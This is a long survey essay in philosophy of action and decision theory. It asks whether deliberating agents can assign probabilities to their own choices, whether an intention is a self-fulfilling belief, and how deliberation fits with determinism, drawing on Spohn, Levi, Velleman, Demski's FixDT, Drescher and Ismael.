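Joyce agrees with Spohn that act credences do not help to justify a choice. According to Liu and Price, he thinks it is always fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But he holds that CDT requires agents to have beliefs about what they will do. To regard an action as under her control, an agent must be certain that it will happen if she decides on it. If she also has a credence that she will decide on it, she has a credence that it will happen. Liu and Price reply that the certainty here is conditional, and that one can have a conditional credence without an unconditional one. Ramsey also thought this was possible. Joyce's main reason for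 requiring these beliefs is that, in his model of deliberation, an agent's confidence that she will decide on an option rises as the option comes to look better.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one according to CDT, whatever q is, so the agent needs q only to work out how much she can expect to get. In some other problems, q affects which option is best.

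Levi also argues that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. In his version, the agent knows how likely each choice is given each forecast. Evidential decision theory uses the reverse, the probability of each forecast given each choice. To calculate the second from the first, she needs unconditional credences about the forecast, and combined with the probabilities she already knows, these imply credences about her own choice.

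This objection depends on how one tells the story. The version used earlier gives EDT the credences that it needs directly, because the predictor's 99 per cent accuracy holds for each choice. If the agent also believes that 99 per cent of each kind of forecast come true, Rabinowicz supplies equations that fix her act credence:

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

The only solution is p = q = 0.5, so the agent has an act credence of exactly one half, even if she never meant to have one. To avoid this, a defender of the strong thesis has to leave gaps in the agent's conditional credences too.

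Richard Jeffrey's original version of evidential decision theory (EDT) gives a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own actions. Levi rejects it for this reason. But he and Rabinowicz both think that EDT can do without probabilities for the agent's own actions, because it only needs the probabilities of consequences given actions.

Rejecting act credences may do more damage to game theory. The economist Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for a solution called correlated equilibrium assumes that the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of actions. These combinations include each player's own action, so each player has act credences. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether the result holds without this assumption, and Levi cites it as an example of how much depends on whether agents can have act credences.

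Hájek also argues that credence gaps are a problem for decision theory. Suppose an agent has no credence in some claim G and is offered a choice between nothing and a million dollars if G is true. She should obviously take the chance of a million, but its expected value is undefined. A defender of the thesis can easily reply when G is about the agent's own act, such as "I will order the red wine". She can see without a credence in G that she should accept the offer, because she can make G true by ordering the red wine and is no worse off for having accepted if she orders the white. Hájek argues more broadly that act credences could play many roles in theories of choice, and he also rejects the betting arguments.

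### Arguments from agency

Many people who find the thesis attractive do not care much about bets. They feel that giving a probability to one's own choice means no longer treating it as a choice. Hájek parodies this view as vague talk about agency and hand-waving about free will, but he also discusses more careful versions.

The philosopher Huw Price argued that from the agent's own standpoint there is no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek replies that there is plenty, including what she did last time and what similar people do. She also has evidence that nobody else has, such as a slight inclination to order the red wine. It would be odd if a waiter could have a credence about her order and she could not. Price has also argued that the agent's authority over her own actions trumps any evidence about them. Hájek thinks this authority gives her more reason to have a credence.

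The philosopher Jennie Louise considers another argument, that deliberating presupposes that one is an agent, while predicting oneself presupposes that one is an object moved by causes outside one's control. But the waiter can predict the diner's order by imagining what she wants and how she will weigh it, without denying that she is an agent. She does not have to deny it either when she predicts her own order. Hájek adds that groups deliberate too. A hiring committee may have a view about whom it will probably appoint, and it has no inner standpoint that it would have to leave to form that view.

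Another of his examples is harder to dismiss. Someone is torn between two job offers, and one of the deans raises the salary by 10,000 dollars. She is still deliberating, but it seems natural for her to think she is now more likely to take that job.

### Looking through the question

Hájek complains that on the DARC thesis an agent's credences vanish when she begins deliberating and reappear when she stops, although she has learned nothing in between. On the standard theory, rational people change their credences by conditioning on new evidence. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps like this are ordinary. Suppose a detective called Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing the garden thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and no other figure is available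 yet. Liu and Price think it matters little whether we say that she still has the old credence, marked as under review.

Unlike the diner, Marple has found new evidence. Liu and Price use what philosophers call transparency to explain why deliberation should suspend a credence even without new evidence. If someone asks a person whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she searches her memory. If someone asks whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window, and so answers a question about her belief by answering one about the weather. The philosopher Richard Moran holds that actions work in the same way. When a person who is free to choose asks what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what there is most reason to do. She comes to know her action by deliberating, not by collecting evidence about herself. Her question "What will I do?" has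 become Hieronymi's other question, whether to do it.

On this account, whether a deliberating agent can give probabilities to her own options depends partly on what one means by a credence. Liu and Price show that she cannot on Ramsey's operational notion, which defines a credence by the choices that reveal it. To find out an agent's credence that she will accept a gamble, one would have to offer her a second gamble on whether she accepts the first. The second gamble adds a reward to accepting or refusing the first, so her response does not reveal any uncertainty about what she will do.

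The thesis fails on some wider notions of an agent. Suppose an agent's phone assistant estimates what she will do from her past purchases and restaurant bookings, and we count its credences as hers wherever she has none of her own. She then has act credences throughout her deliberation. Liu and Price would say that the assistant is not part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for what she decides, but they don't think everyone has to use the word "agent" their way.

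Liu and Price apply the same diagnosis to Joyce. Although he rejects the slogan, in 2007 he defended what he calls the evidential autonomy thesis, that a rational agent, while deliberating, may legitimately ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. On Ramsey's view, the agent has no belief about her action until she has formed an intention, and the belief then rests on that intention, whereas Joyce thinks that forming the intention partly consists in coming to believe that one will act. Both deny that earlier evidence has to constrain the outcome, and Liu and Price conclude that the dispute is mostly about which states to call beliefs. They also find Joyce's wording too weak, because he says that the agent *may* ignore the evidence, while they think she has stopped asking the question it bears on.

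This explains a good deal of the dispute, but probably not all of it. Hieronymi's prospective parent stays confident that she will adopt a child while she weighs the reasons. She need not consult this confidence to decide, so the case is compatible with Joyce's thesis as he worded it. It is less clearly compatible with the claim that someone who is deliberating is not concerned at all with evidence about what she will do. If her confidence still leads her to clear out the spare room, it seems perverse to call it merely a record of a credence she used to have. Transparency is a good reason to think she cannot decide by predicting what she will do, but not as good a reason to think she cannot have a prediction while she deliberates.

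### Resolutions and later choices

Vavova (2016) argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* that deliberation complicates prediction but does not crowd it out, a position between the two sides. Her main example, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People who marry or decide to give up smoking are in much the same position.

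Vavova compares two runners who each have a 30 per cent chance of running a race. The first may give up training, while the second trains reliably but can only enter by winning a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her 30 per cent as the second treats hers, because whether she gives up is up to her. The figure is still evidence that training will be hard and that she should perhaps find someone to train with. Similarly, a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to quit in a way that almost guarantees failure.

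So Vavova keeps the act credence but changes its role. She is less definite about what the change is. Perhaps the first runner should be more confident of success than her record suggests, or perhaps she should treat her record as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery. The first suggestion looks like wishful thinking, unless the runner can point to something that is different this time.

Her example also combines a present choice with later ones. The runner is deciding now whether to make a resolution, but whether she keeps it depends on what she decides on many cold mornings over the next few months. Most defenders of the strong thesis allow the runner to have credences about what she will decide then. Levi thinks a person can take the same predictive attitude to her own later choices as to anybody else's. Ramsey, as Liu and Price note, thought one could ask "Shall I be able to keep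 it up?", but only by dissociating oneself from one's future self. Joyce also restricts evidential autonomy to what the agent is deciding now. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls uncertainty about one's own later choices "agentive uncertainty".

Liu and Price illustrate the difference between deciding and forecasting with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question and leaves the toast, she can charge him for it, because his answer was a decision. His answer to the second is a forecast, and if it is wrong she can only be annoyed. After a week of bad forecasts, she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. The second question is now odd because he can answer it only by answering the first.

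Planning often requires forecasts of one's later choices. Rabinowicz gives a game in which X can end play at once, with 9 for each player, or pass the move to Y. Y can end play with 0 each or pass the move back to X, who then chooses between 0 each and 10 each. Suppose X is sure that Y will pass. Continuing is then better than taking the 9 only if X's credence that she will choose the 10 at the end is above 0.9. If she cannot have a credence about that later choice, she cannot make the comparison. In 1978 Spohn seems to have considered extending his thesis to future actions, but by 1999 he allowed agents to have probabilities for them.

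Present choices are not always easy to separate from later ones. In Hájek's example, he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, when his local pub sells two pizzas for the price of one, and he believes that he will choose next Tuesday as he does tonight. A credence about next Tuesday's choice would then give him one about tonight's. Rabinowicz mentions a more extreme case, an absent-minded agent who cannot tell whether she has faced a choice before. To work out where her options lead, she may need to estimate what she does on the other occasions. Since she knows that she reasons in the same way each time, the estimate also applies to her present choice.

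## Is a decision a belief that makes itself true?

When the guest at the bed and breakfast says "I'm going to have toast", he may be deciding or forecasting. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began her book *Intention* (1957) with this difference. One of her examples is "I am going to fail this exam". Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, explain that the speaker may be estimating her chances because she has done too little work, or she may mean to fail, perhaps to impress someone she is in love with. If asked why, she will give evidence that failure is likely if she is making an estimate, or say what is good about failing if she is expressing an intention. The same fact can serve in both answers, because a student will probably fail a very hard exam and might also fail it on purpose to prove a point.

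Anscombe also claimed that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The woman in the stuffy room does not have to watch her hand to know that she is opening the window. According to Marušić and Schwenkler's *Agency and Evidence*, Anscombe traced this practical knowledge to the reasoning by which a person decides what to do, and explicitly claimed it only for present actions. But she thought that statements of intention about the future rest on similar reasoning, about what it would be good to make happen rather than what is likely.

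"I am going to fail" is a statement about the future, and someone who says it sincerely seems to believe it. If she isn't relying on evidence that she will fail, what entitles her to the belief?

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman argued in the 1980s that an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates his view with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. She has some desire to do each, and on Velleman's account she also has a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This gives her an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, that motive may tip the balance towards staying up, and likewise for going to bed.

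Not every belief that makes itself true is an intention. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, describes an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep. He knows that this belief keeps him awake, but he does not intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore counts such a belief as an intention only if the agent understands that holding it will make it true, and holds it because she wants it to come true.

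Velleman calls Tamsin's position epistemic freedom. She may adopt either of two incompatible beliefs, that she will go to bed or that she will stay up, and she will be right whichever she adopts. Once she adopts one, she has evidence for it, because she knows that she holds it and that holding it will make it true. Her freedom is limited if she has evidence that somebody has glued her to the armchair, because she then can't know that believing she will go to bed would make it true. Velleman also accepts the stranger consequence that nobody can decide to do something she is already very strongly motivated to do, presumably because her belief would make no difference to whether she does it.

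Velleman uses epistemic freedom to explain why the future feels open. Holton quotes him in *Free Will XV* as saying that there may be no one way we must describe the future to describe it correctly, even if the laws of nature allow only one future. On his account, people who notice that they could correctly say any of several things about their next act mistake this for a gap in the chain of causes.

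Claim (b) traced the sense of having open alternatives to ignorance of one's own action, but Velleman's agent need not be ignorant. Velleman adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a nurse takes a patient wherever the doctor says she will. Even if the doctor already knows which ward that will be, he would have been right if he had named another. Similarly, if a reliable partner tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, she can believe it and still recognise that if she had believed she would stay up, that belief would have come true too.

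Joyce and the philosopher Jenann Ismael defend a version without the desire for self-knowledge. They hold that Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she *decides* to go to bed. Because forming the belief is making the decision, she doesn't need evidence for it, just as a person who says "I hereby promise" doesn't need evidence that she is about to promise.

### Does the evidence come too late?

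Paul Grice argued in 1971, as Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya have since, that nobody is entitled to form a belief because of evidence she will have once she has formed it. Before Tamsin makes up her mind, she can have adequate evidence for at most one of her two possible beliefs, yet Velleman says she may form either.

In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) compares intention with what William James called faith. James imagines that he is stuck while climbing in the Alps and can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never done anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can. Either belief about whether he will succeed would make itself true, because confidence would steady his feet and get him across, while doubt would make him hesitate until he was exhausted and fell.

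Holton separates Langton's worry about whether people can form beliefs in this way from her worry about whether they ought to. To illustrate the first, he imagines a box containing a square of card that is whatever colour one believes it to be. It is hard to see how anyone could just come to believe that the card is green, even though the belief would be correct.

On the second worry, Fernandes adapts a case of Langton's. Carlo gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him for Christmas, because his mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. If he comes to expect a toy bear, he will be right, but until then he has no reason to expect a bear rather than something else. The belief would be wishful thinking, even if he has worked out what his mother is doing.

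Velleman answers that the agent always has the evidence by the time she holds the belief, so it meets the standards that beliefs have to meet. But the objection was about forming the belief, not holding it, and Carlo could defend expecting a bear in the same way.

Langton also objects that Velleman's theory implies that people are systematically wrong about themselves. If Velleman is right, a shopper who intends to buy butter puts it in her basket partly because she wants to know what she is doing. But if asked whether that was her aim, she would say no. She would then be mistaken about why she acts whenever she acts on an intention, which is an odd result for a theory that should explain how people know what they are doing.

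Fernandes doubts that Velleman has explained the feeling of freedom. She describes Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim in a river full of crocodiles if he came to believe that he would. But he is too frightened of them to form the belief, and he does not feel free to swim. So for an agent to feel free, it is not enough that a belief would come true if she formed it. She must also feel free to form it, which is very close to the feeling Velleman set out to explain. Fernandes thinks claim (b) is more promising, with the modest requirement, taken from Levi, that the agent's beliefs do not rule out any of her options. Her objection is weaker against the idea that a decision is a belief, because someone could accept that idea and explain the feeling of freedom differently.

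### Creating the truth

Setiya disagrees with Velleman in part, but he too gives beliefs about what one will do a central place in practical knowledge. He therefore needs to explain what entitles an agent to these beliefs, and he cannot just say that they would come true.

Marušić and Schwenkler deny that the agent needs prior evidence that she will act. They take from Velleman a distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. Someone forecasting an election tries to reflect what will happen anyway. A man deciding whether to go to a wedding treats the answer to "Will I go?" as depending on his own reasoning, so there is no independent answer for his reasoning to reflect. On their view, an intention is a belief about what one will do, held because of one's reasons for doing it. The agent is committed to making this belief true,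 and they deny that it is a leap of faith or that it comes true because she holds it.

This view distinguishes Tamsin, who can walk to the bedroom, from Carlo, who can get the bear only by expecting it. It applies less well to James's climber, who can decide to jump but cannot decide to land safely. Marušić and Schwenkler think that a basketball player taking a free throw cannot rationally believe outright that he will score. He intends to score provided that he does not shoot wrongly.

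They argue that their account is the simplest explanation of several familiar facts. It explains transparency, since the answer a person reaches by weighing reasons is itself her belief about what she will do. It also explains why people express an intention by asserting that they will do something, and why Petra, who intends to be in Paris in February, arranges to meet her friends there and not in New York.

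But people seem to intend things they doubt they will do. Michael Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but suspects he will ride past it on autopilot. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the cyclist only partially intends to stop and only partially believes that he will, which is why he would say "I intend to stop" and not "I will stop". The reply is consistent, but it means that a great many ordinary intentions are partial.

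Another objection is that Petra knows her flight will contribute to global warming but does not intend it to. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that she bases this belief on evidence about flying, whereas she bases her belief that she will fly on what she wants to do in Paris.

Philosophers still disagree about whether intending to do something is the same as believing that one is going to do it. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, argues that Marušić and Schwenkler's defence of this view fails to account for several features of intentions and how people express them. *Intention as Belief* (2021) goes further than Marušić and Schwenkler, and proposes that in the fundamental case, the intention to do something, the belief that one is going to do it and the fact that one is going to do it are all the same thing.

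### Two chances of 80 per cent

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler return to the marathon example that Vavova took from Marušić, but here whether one runner takes part depends on both the lottery and her own resolve. Leaving aside injuries and other accidents, she has an 80 per cent chance of getting a starting place and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running. On those assumptions, a bookmaker would put the chance that she gets a place and runs at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

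Her decision doesn't change her uncertainty about the lottery. She can't decide to win a place, so she decides to run *if* she wins one. But she can't make her decision conditional on whether she chooses to run, because that is what she is deciding. If she said "I'll start training and see how I feel", she would not yet have decided to run.

Marušić and Schwenkler think the runner could make her decision conditional on not being injured. An injured ankle and a wish to sleep in might both lead her to stay at home, but only the ankle would give her a reason not to run. A resolute runner therefore concludes "I will run if I get a place", taking injuries and family emergencies as understood exceptions. She assigns a probability to getting a place through the lottery, but not to keeping her resolve.

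They argue that assigning a probability to her resolve would make her view of the future incoherent. Suppose she compares ways of training, as decision theory recommends, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to running the race if she joins a training group. Once she has decided, she is committed to saying "I will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't."

Like Vavova, they think she should still take the 20 per cent into account when she plans, for example by watching *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race. They also accept that the 20 per cent can prevent her from *knowing* that she will run. They compare her to someone who often makes mistakes in long calculations but does this one correctly. He has reached the right answer properly, but he does not know that it is right.

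This is awkward for the learning account, on which deciding is coming to *know* which action one will take. If Marušić and Schwenkler are right, a person can make a good decision to do something hard and end up with a belief that is not knowledge. A defender could say that the runner knows she will try, or that she will learn the rest on the day, but either answer limits what she can learn just by deciding.

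Their ban on predicting is harder to accept. The runner joins the training group because she is more likely to finish if she does, and it is hard to see how she could compare this with training alone without predicting what she would do in each case. They can answer that she is choosing means to an end and need not turn the comparison into a forecast. But suppose her sister asks whether to buy a non-refundable train ticket to come and watch. The sister should assume a chance of about 64 per cent, and it would be strange if the runner had to advise her as though it were 80. Vavova's view, on which the runner keeps the figure for her own resolve, seems to handle the sister's question better.

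### Choosing among accurate beliefs

Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, gives a formal theory of agents whose beliefs affect the things they are about. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory". In the Harry Potter books, people can walk through a wall to a railway platform only if they believe that they can. An agent that started with an ordinary probability for getting through would already be stuck with it, whether or not it was high enough for the magic to work. Demski's agent starts instead with a function f. For each probability p that the agent might give to an event, f(p) is how likely the event would be if the agent gave it that probability. (In the full theory, p and f(p) are probability distributions over everything that might happen.) The agent then chooses p under two constraints:

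- Epistemic constraint: p must be a fixed point of f, meaning that f(p) = p. The belief is then accurate if the agent holds it.
- Instrumental constraint: among the fixed points, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that if James's climber has confidence p that he will get across, his chance of doing so is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

| Confidence p | Chance of getting across, f(p) | Is the belief accurate? |
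|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | no, too confident |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | no, not confident enough |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

The accurate beliefs are exactly the solutions of 3p² − 2p³ = p. This factorises to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, 1/2 and 1. A climber who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer any of them. If getting across is worth 10 to him and falling is worth 0, the three beliefs have expected values of 0, 5 and 10, so under the instrumental constraint he should be certain that he will get across.

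In the earlier example, the breathing rate of 16 that MacKay's scientist could safely announce was a fixed point. Bob, who acts exactly when he hears a probability below one half, has no fixed point. Demski excludes people like Bob by requiring f to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. If Bob's probability of acting fell very rapidly but not instantly as the announced probability rose past one half, he would have a fixed point close to one half.

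Demski then treats ordinary actions in the same way. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to turn on when the robot is confident enough that it will, and to stay off otherwise. The robot does not need a separate list of actions. It controls the motor by choosing what to believe about it, so its decisions would literally be beliefs that make themselves true.

None of this answers Grice and Langton, because the climber has no more evidence for certainty than for despair until he adopts one. But the theory does make clear that he needs evidence about f, since without that evidence he could not tell that confidence would help him.

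Learning f is difficult because an agent can observe whether something happens but not how likely it was. If the climber practises over a safety net, certain each time that he will fall, and always falls, the results fit the function above. They also fit the theory that he would fall however confident he was. Both make the same prediction at p = 0, so further falls cannot show which is right. Demski's general point is that an agent may never lose confidence in a hypothesis that wrongly rules out a good fixed point, because it never tries the belief that would refute it.

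An agent may do better with fixed points that attract nearby beliefs. If the climber starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting his confidence to match his actual chance, it rises to about 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, and approaches 1. If he starts at 0.4, it falls to about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, and approaches 0. The fixed points at 0 and 1 therefore attract nearby beliefs, while the one at 1/2 repels them. Demski thinks agents can probably learn attracting fixed points, since experience reinforces beliefs that push towards them. A review published with the post sketches how an agent could learn this way which of two systems it controls, when the other behaves like a fair coin.

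But the fixed points that attract can be terrible. In Demski's example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs help to cause them, and each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecast. Its reporters raise their forecasts in an honest attempt to be accurate, and the runs increase. The network could publish forecasts 10 per cent lower than it believes, but this would be dishonest, and viewers who noticed might add the 10 per cent back. Demski offers these as reasons for pessimism, not as proof that the theory cannot work.

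### Do the facts settle whether one will go to the beach?

In 2025, contributors to the online forum LessWrong argued about whether self-fulfilling beliefs are an exception to the rule that one should believe what is true. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* disputes the claim that the facts leave some beliefs open because they are self-fulfilling. Its example is "I will go to the beach this evening", whose truth depends on whether the speaker goes.

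The post replies that "snow is white" is also true if snow is white and false if it isn't. Someone who has never seen snow may have to wait until her plane lands to find out, just as she has to wait until evening to find out whether it will rain. Her actions are as much a part of reality as snow and rain. Her belief about the beach can easily turn out false: a tsunami may wash the sand away, she may catch a cold, or she may not feel like going when evening comes. The post concludes that such beliefs are not special.

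It also questions whether there is any circle. On the ordinary view, a person believes that she will go to the beach because she has decided to go, not the other way round. If so, the belief does not bring about the trip, and Velleman is wrong about what a decision is.

One commenter answered with a link to *FixDT*, where the agent settles what to believe before there is a fact for the belief to match. The post's author replied that the post makes no claim about cases in which the world responds to the belief itself. Another commenter objected that the future may be unfixed, and that a belief about a random nuclear decay would then be left open too. A third compared decisions to computations. If F is a long calculation that returns 5, and G adds 10 to that result, then G depends on F, although it makes little sense to say that the number 15 depends on the number 5. Similarly, whether someone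 goes to the beach can depend on their decision even if everything is determined. This commenter also warned that deciding on the basis of beliefs about one's own decision can lead to self-fulfilling proofs.

The post is right that sincerely believing "I will go to the beach" is not enough to make it true, as the tsunami example shows. But its argument does not apply to the climber. Given the facts about the ledge, his legs and how confidence affects his footing, any of three beliefs would be accurate if he held it, and those facts do not include which one he will hold. In a deterministic world, a complete description would include that too, but while he is deciding he has to work from a description that leaves it out. On that description, he could be right to be certain of getting across or certain of falling.

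## What does deciding look like from outside, and does it still make a difference?

In a deterministic world, an observer who knew everything about the ledge, the climber's legs and the activity in his brain could work out what he will decide. If a third-person account can include all this, we may wonder what his deliberating adds.

### A machine that chooses

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argues in *Good and Real* (2006) that free choice arises from deterministic mechanisms. He supports this with computational models of choice and of reasoning about what would happen if one did this or that. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he counts people among the machines that make choices and says we need not suppose that free will is an exception to determinism.

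A simple choice machine holds a model of its surroundings, runs the model once for each option, scores the results and performs the option with the best score. Suppose that one controls the window in the stuffy room. A run might go like this:

1. The machine reads its thermometers, which show 27 degrees indoors and 15 outdoors.
2. It copies its model of the room, sets the window in the copy to "shut" and runs the copy forward ten minutes. The copy reaches 28 degrees, which scores 3.
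3. It makes a fresh copy, sets the window to "open" and runs that forward. This copy reaches 22 degrees, which scores 7.
4. It compares 3 with 7 and starts the motor that opens the window.

An engineer with the program and the two temperatures could have worked out before step 1 that the window would open. But until step 4, nothing in the machine's memory recorded which option it would take. In step 2 it calculated the consequences of leaving the window shut, which it was never going to do. It could not have skipped the step on those grounds, because only the comparison of scores ruled that option out. The calculation also mattered to the outcome. If the machine had detected heavy rain and opening the window had scored 2, the same program would have left it shut.

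### What "could" means

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses this kind of search to explain what people mean when they say they could have done something else. Some of the earliest AI programs were planners, which searched for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A planner can begin at the starting state and keep adding states it has a way to get to, labelling each one "reachable". If someone can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, then Berkeley is reachable from San Jose. The planner has to label its own actions reachable from the outset, or it would have nothing to search.

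Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that the label "reachable" feels from inside like being able to go somewhere at any time. On this view, "I could reach X" means that some chain of actions would lead to X if one took them. So a man who would never jump off a cliff can truly say that he could jump, because he means that his search includes jumping as an option. It may still be physically impossible that he will jump, but that is a claim about which option the search will select.

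Planners also rule states out. *Possibility and Could-ness* gives the example of covering a board with dominoes when one square is missing. If the squares are coloured so that every domino must cover one grey and one yellow, a board with unequal numbers of the two colours is impossible to cover. A planner can work this out before it searches, and so avoid a pointless search. It can't use determinism to shorten a search in the same way, because it can't find out which action it will choose until the search is over. People who hear that the world is deterministic tend to miss this difference and conclude that every action but one is impossible too, and so was never really available.

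One commenter objected that this kind of possibility is only ignorance. Someone who did not understand celestial mechanics might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, and after learning the theory might still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to. This only means that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. A defender can answer that the window machine, unlike Mars, compares its options, and that what it does depends on what its model predicts for each.

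Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that people never consider most of the things they could do, such as jumping off a cliff in fancy dress. A state is better defined as reachable if a search would find a route to it, even if nobody runs that search.

Yudkowsky also holds that possibility is in the mind, and asks which arrangement of quarks corresponds to "there could be four apples on the table". Another commenter suggested that there couldn't be a fourth apple on a table attached to a pressure-sensitive detonator. That seems a fair correction, because whether the planner is right to label an outcome "reachable" depends on the table.

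Yudkowsky insisted in the discussion that choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently. Someone answered that this was a matter of definition, not fact. It partly is, and Taylor, who thought deliberation presupposes a freedom incompatible with determinism, would presumably not have called step 4 a choice. But whatever we call it, we can ask whether the search makes a difference to the window.

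### Copies of the world

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three conditions a physical system must meet to deliberate. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, including its own place in it, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

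In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and she values exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She should take the bus if the bus has a higher expected utility.

For each action, the agent needs a copy of her model in which she takes that action. Ordinary computers copy information so easily that people hardly notice it. Adlam and colleagues count even looking up the same stored number for several calculations as copying it. An agent can't reuse an unknown quantum state in this way, because a calculation uses the state up, and undoing the calculation to recover the state erases the result.

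The reason is the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a device perfectly copies each of two quantum states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the device receives a combination of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two real copies of the combination would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + βα|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if α or β is 0, so no device can copy every state.

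A purely quantum system therefore cannot make the copies that deliberation requires, except approximately. Adlam and colleagues argue that it would fail even if its surroundings supplied unlimited perfect copies, because no quantum operation can compare the results and always perform the better action. This is a problem for theories that locate free will in quantum effects. The conditions neither require determinism nor rule it out. An agent may choose with some randomness, as long as its modelling and selection are not entirely random.

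One might object that an agent could do without a model, and just look up the right action for each situation in a table. A thermostat works much like this. Adlam and colleagues reply that in a complex environment the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, times and goals, and it would be little help in a situation that nobody had foreseen. They admit that for ordinary machines the difference is one of degree, and that other researchers use "agency" more loosely. But their account makes clear that the alternatives in a deliberation are physically present in one sense. The window in the room is never left shut, but the run in which it stays shut really does happen inside the machine. (Some people deny that there are any facts about what untaken actions would have led to, but they need not deny that the run takes place.)

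### Putting the chooser into physics

Ismael, in *Physics and Free Will*, thinks that the trouble over freedom comes from two pictures that work well separately and clash when people combine them. In practical reasoning, people picture themselves as entering the causal order from outside and moving their bodies. In physics, laws and initial conditions fix how those bodies move. She calls such pictures façades, meaning useful simplifications that hide a good deal of complexity. The idea that a table is continuous matter is another façade, and it is good enough for anyone who needs to avoid walking into one. The clash produces a short argument:

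1. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe entail all our actions.
2. We have no control over the initial conditions.
3. We have no control over the laws.
4. So we have no control over our actions.

According to Hoefer's (2016) review of *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael rejects both 2 and 3. Against 2, she points out that in classical physics the future and the laws entail the past, just as the past and the laws entail the future, yet nobody feels that next week is forcing them to do anything. If the woman in the stuffy room had left the window shut, the past would have been different in tiny ways that no one would notice. Hoefer says that the woman's action constrains the past but does not cause anything there.

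Ismael's argument against 3 is that the laws describing the universe as a whole summarise a pattern of events that includes our actions. Hoefer doubts that this helps, because in a simple Newtonian world the laws for small systems already give determinism, as long as the description leaves nothing out. He thinks rejecting 2 is enough.

However, a constraint on microscopic details of the past is a very weak kind of control. Nobody could aim at it or use it for anything, and a defender of the argument could say that premise 2 was about control in the ordinary sense. The symmetry of the laws is more useful for countering the idea that the past forces people to act as they do. The argument also leaves out how the initial conditions lead to the open window. They do so through the woman's deliberation, and her control over the window, in the ordinary sense, consists in that.

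In *The Open Universe*, Ismael explains why the future seems open to someone who is part of the world. Her first example is like the case of Bob, who defies every forecast he reads. If someone asks a computer whether the next word on its screen will be "no", it will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no", although any other computer could answer correctly. If someone asks it instead what the next word will be, any word it displays will be correct.

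Ismael calls both effects interference, and thinks that people's beliefs about their own future also interfere with that future. Ismael argues that if an action depends on a decision, evidence about the action's causes bears on it mainly through that decision, and adds nothing once the agent has decided. Ismael concludes that the agent cannot find out what she will do by bypassing the decision.

This complicates claim (b), that the sense of having open alternatives comes from ignorance of one's own action. Someone looking out over a landscape sees it gradually, but does not think the parts she hasn't seen yet are undecided. Ismael agrees with the physicist Roger Penrose that we need to explain the feeling that we can *affect* the future, not how hard the future is to guess.

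The future presumably also feels open to someone who would eat porridge whatever MacKay's observer told her, so the possibility of defying forecasts cannot fully explain why it feels open. The point about decisions applies to her too, because her eating the porridge depends on her deciding to. This does not show that evidence is worthless before the decision. Hieronymi's prospective parent had good evidence that she would adopt a child, but she still had to decide to adopt.

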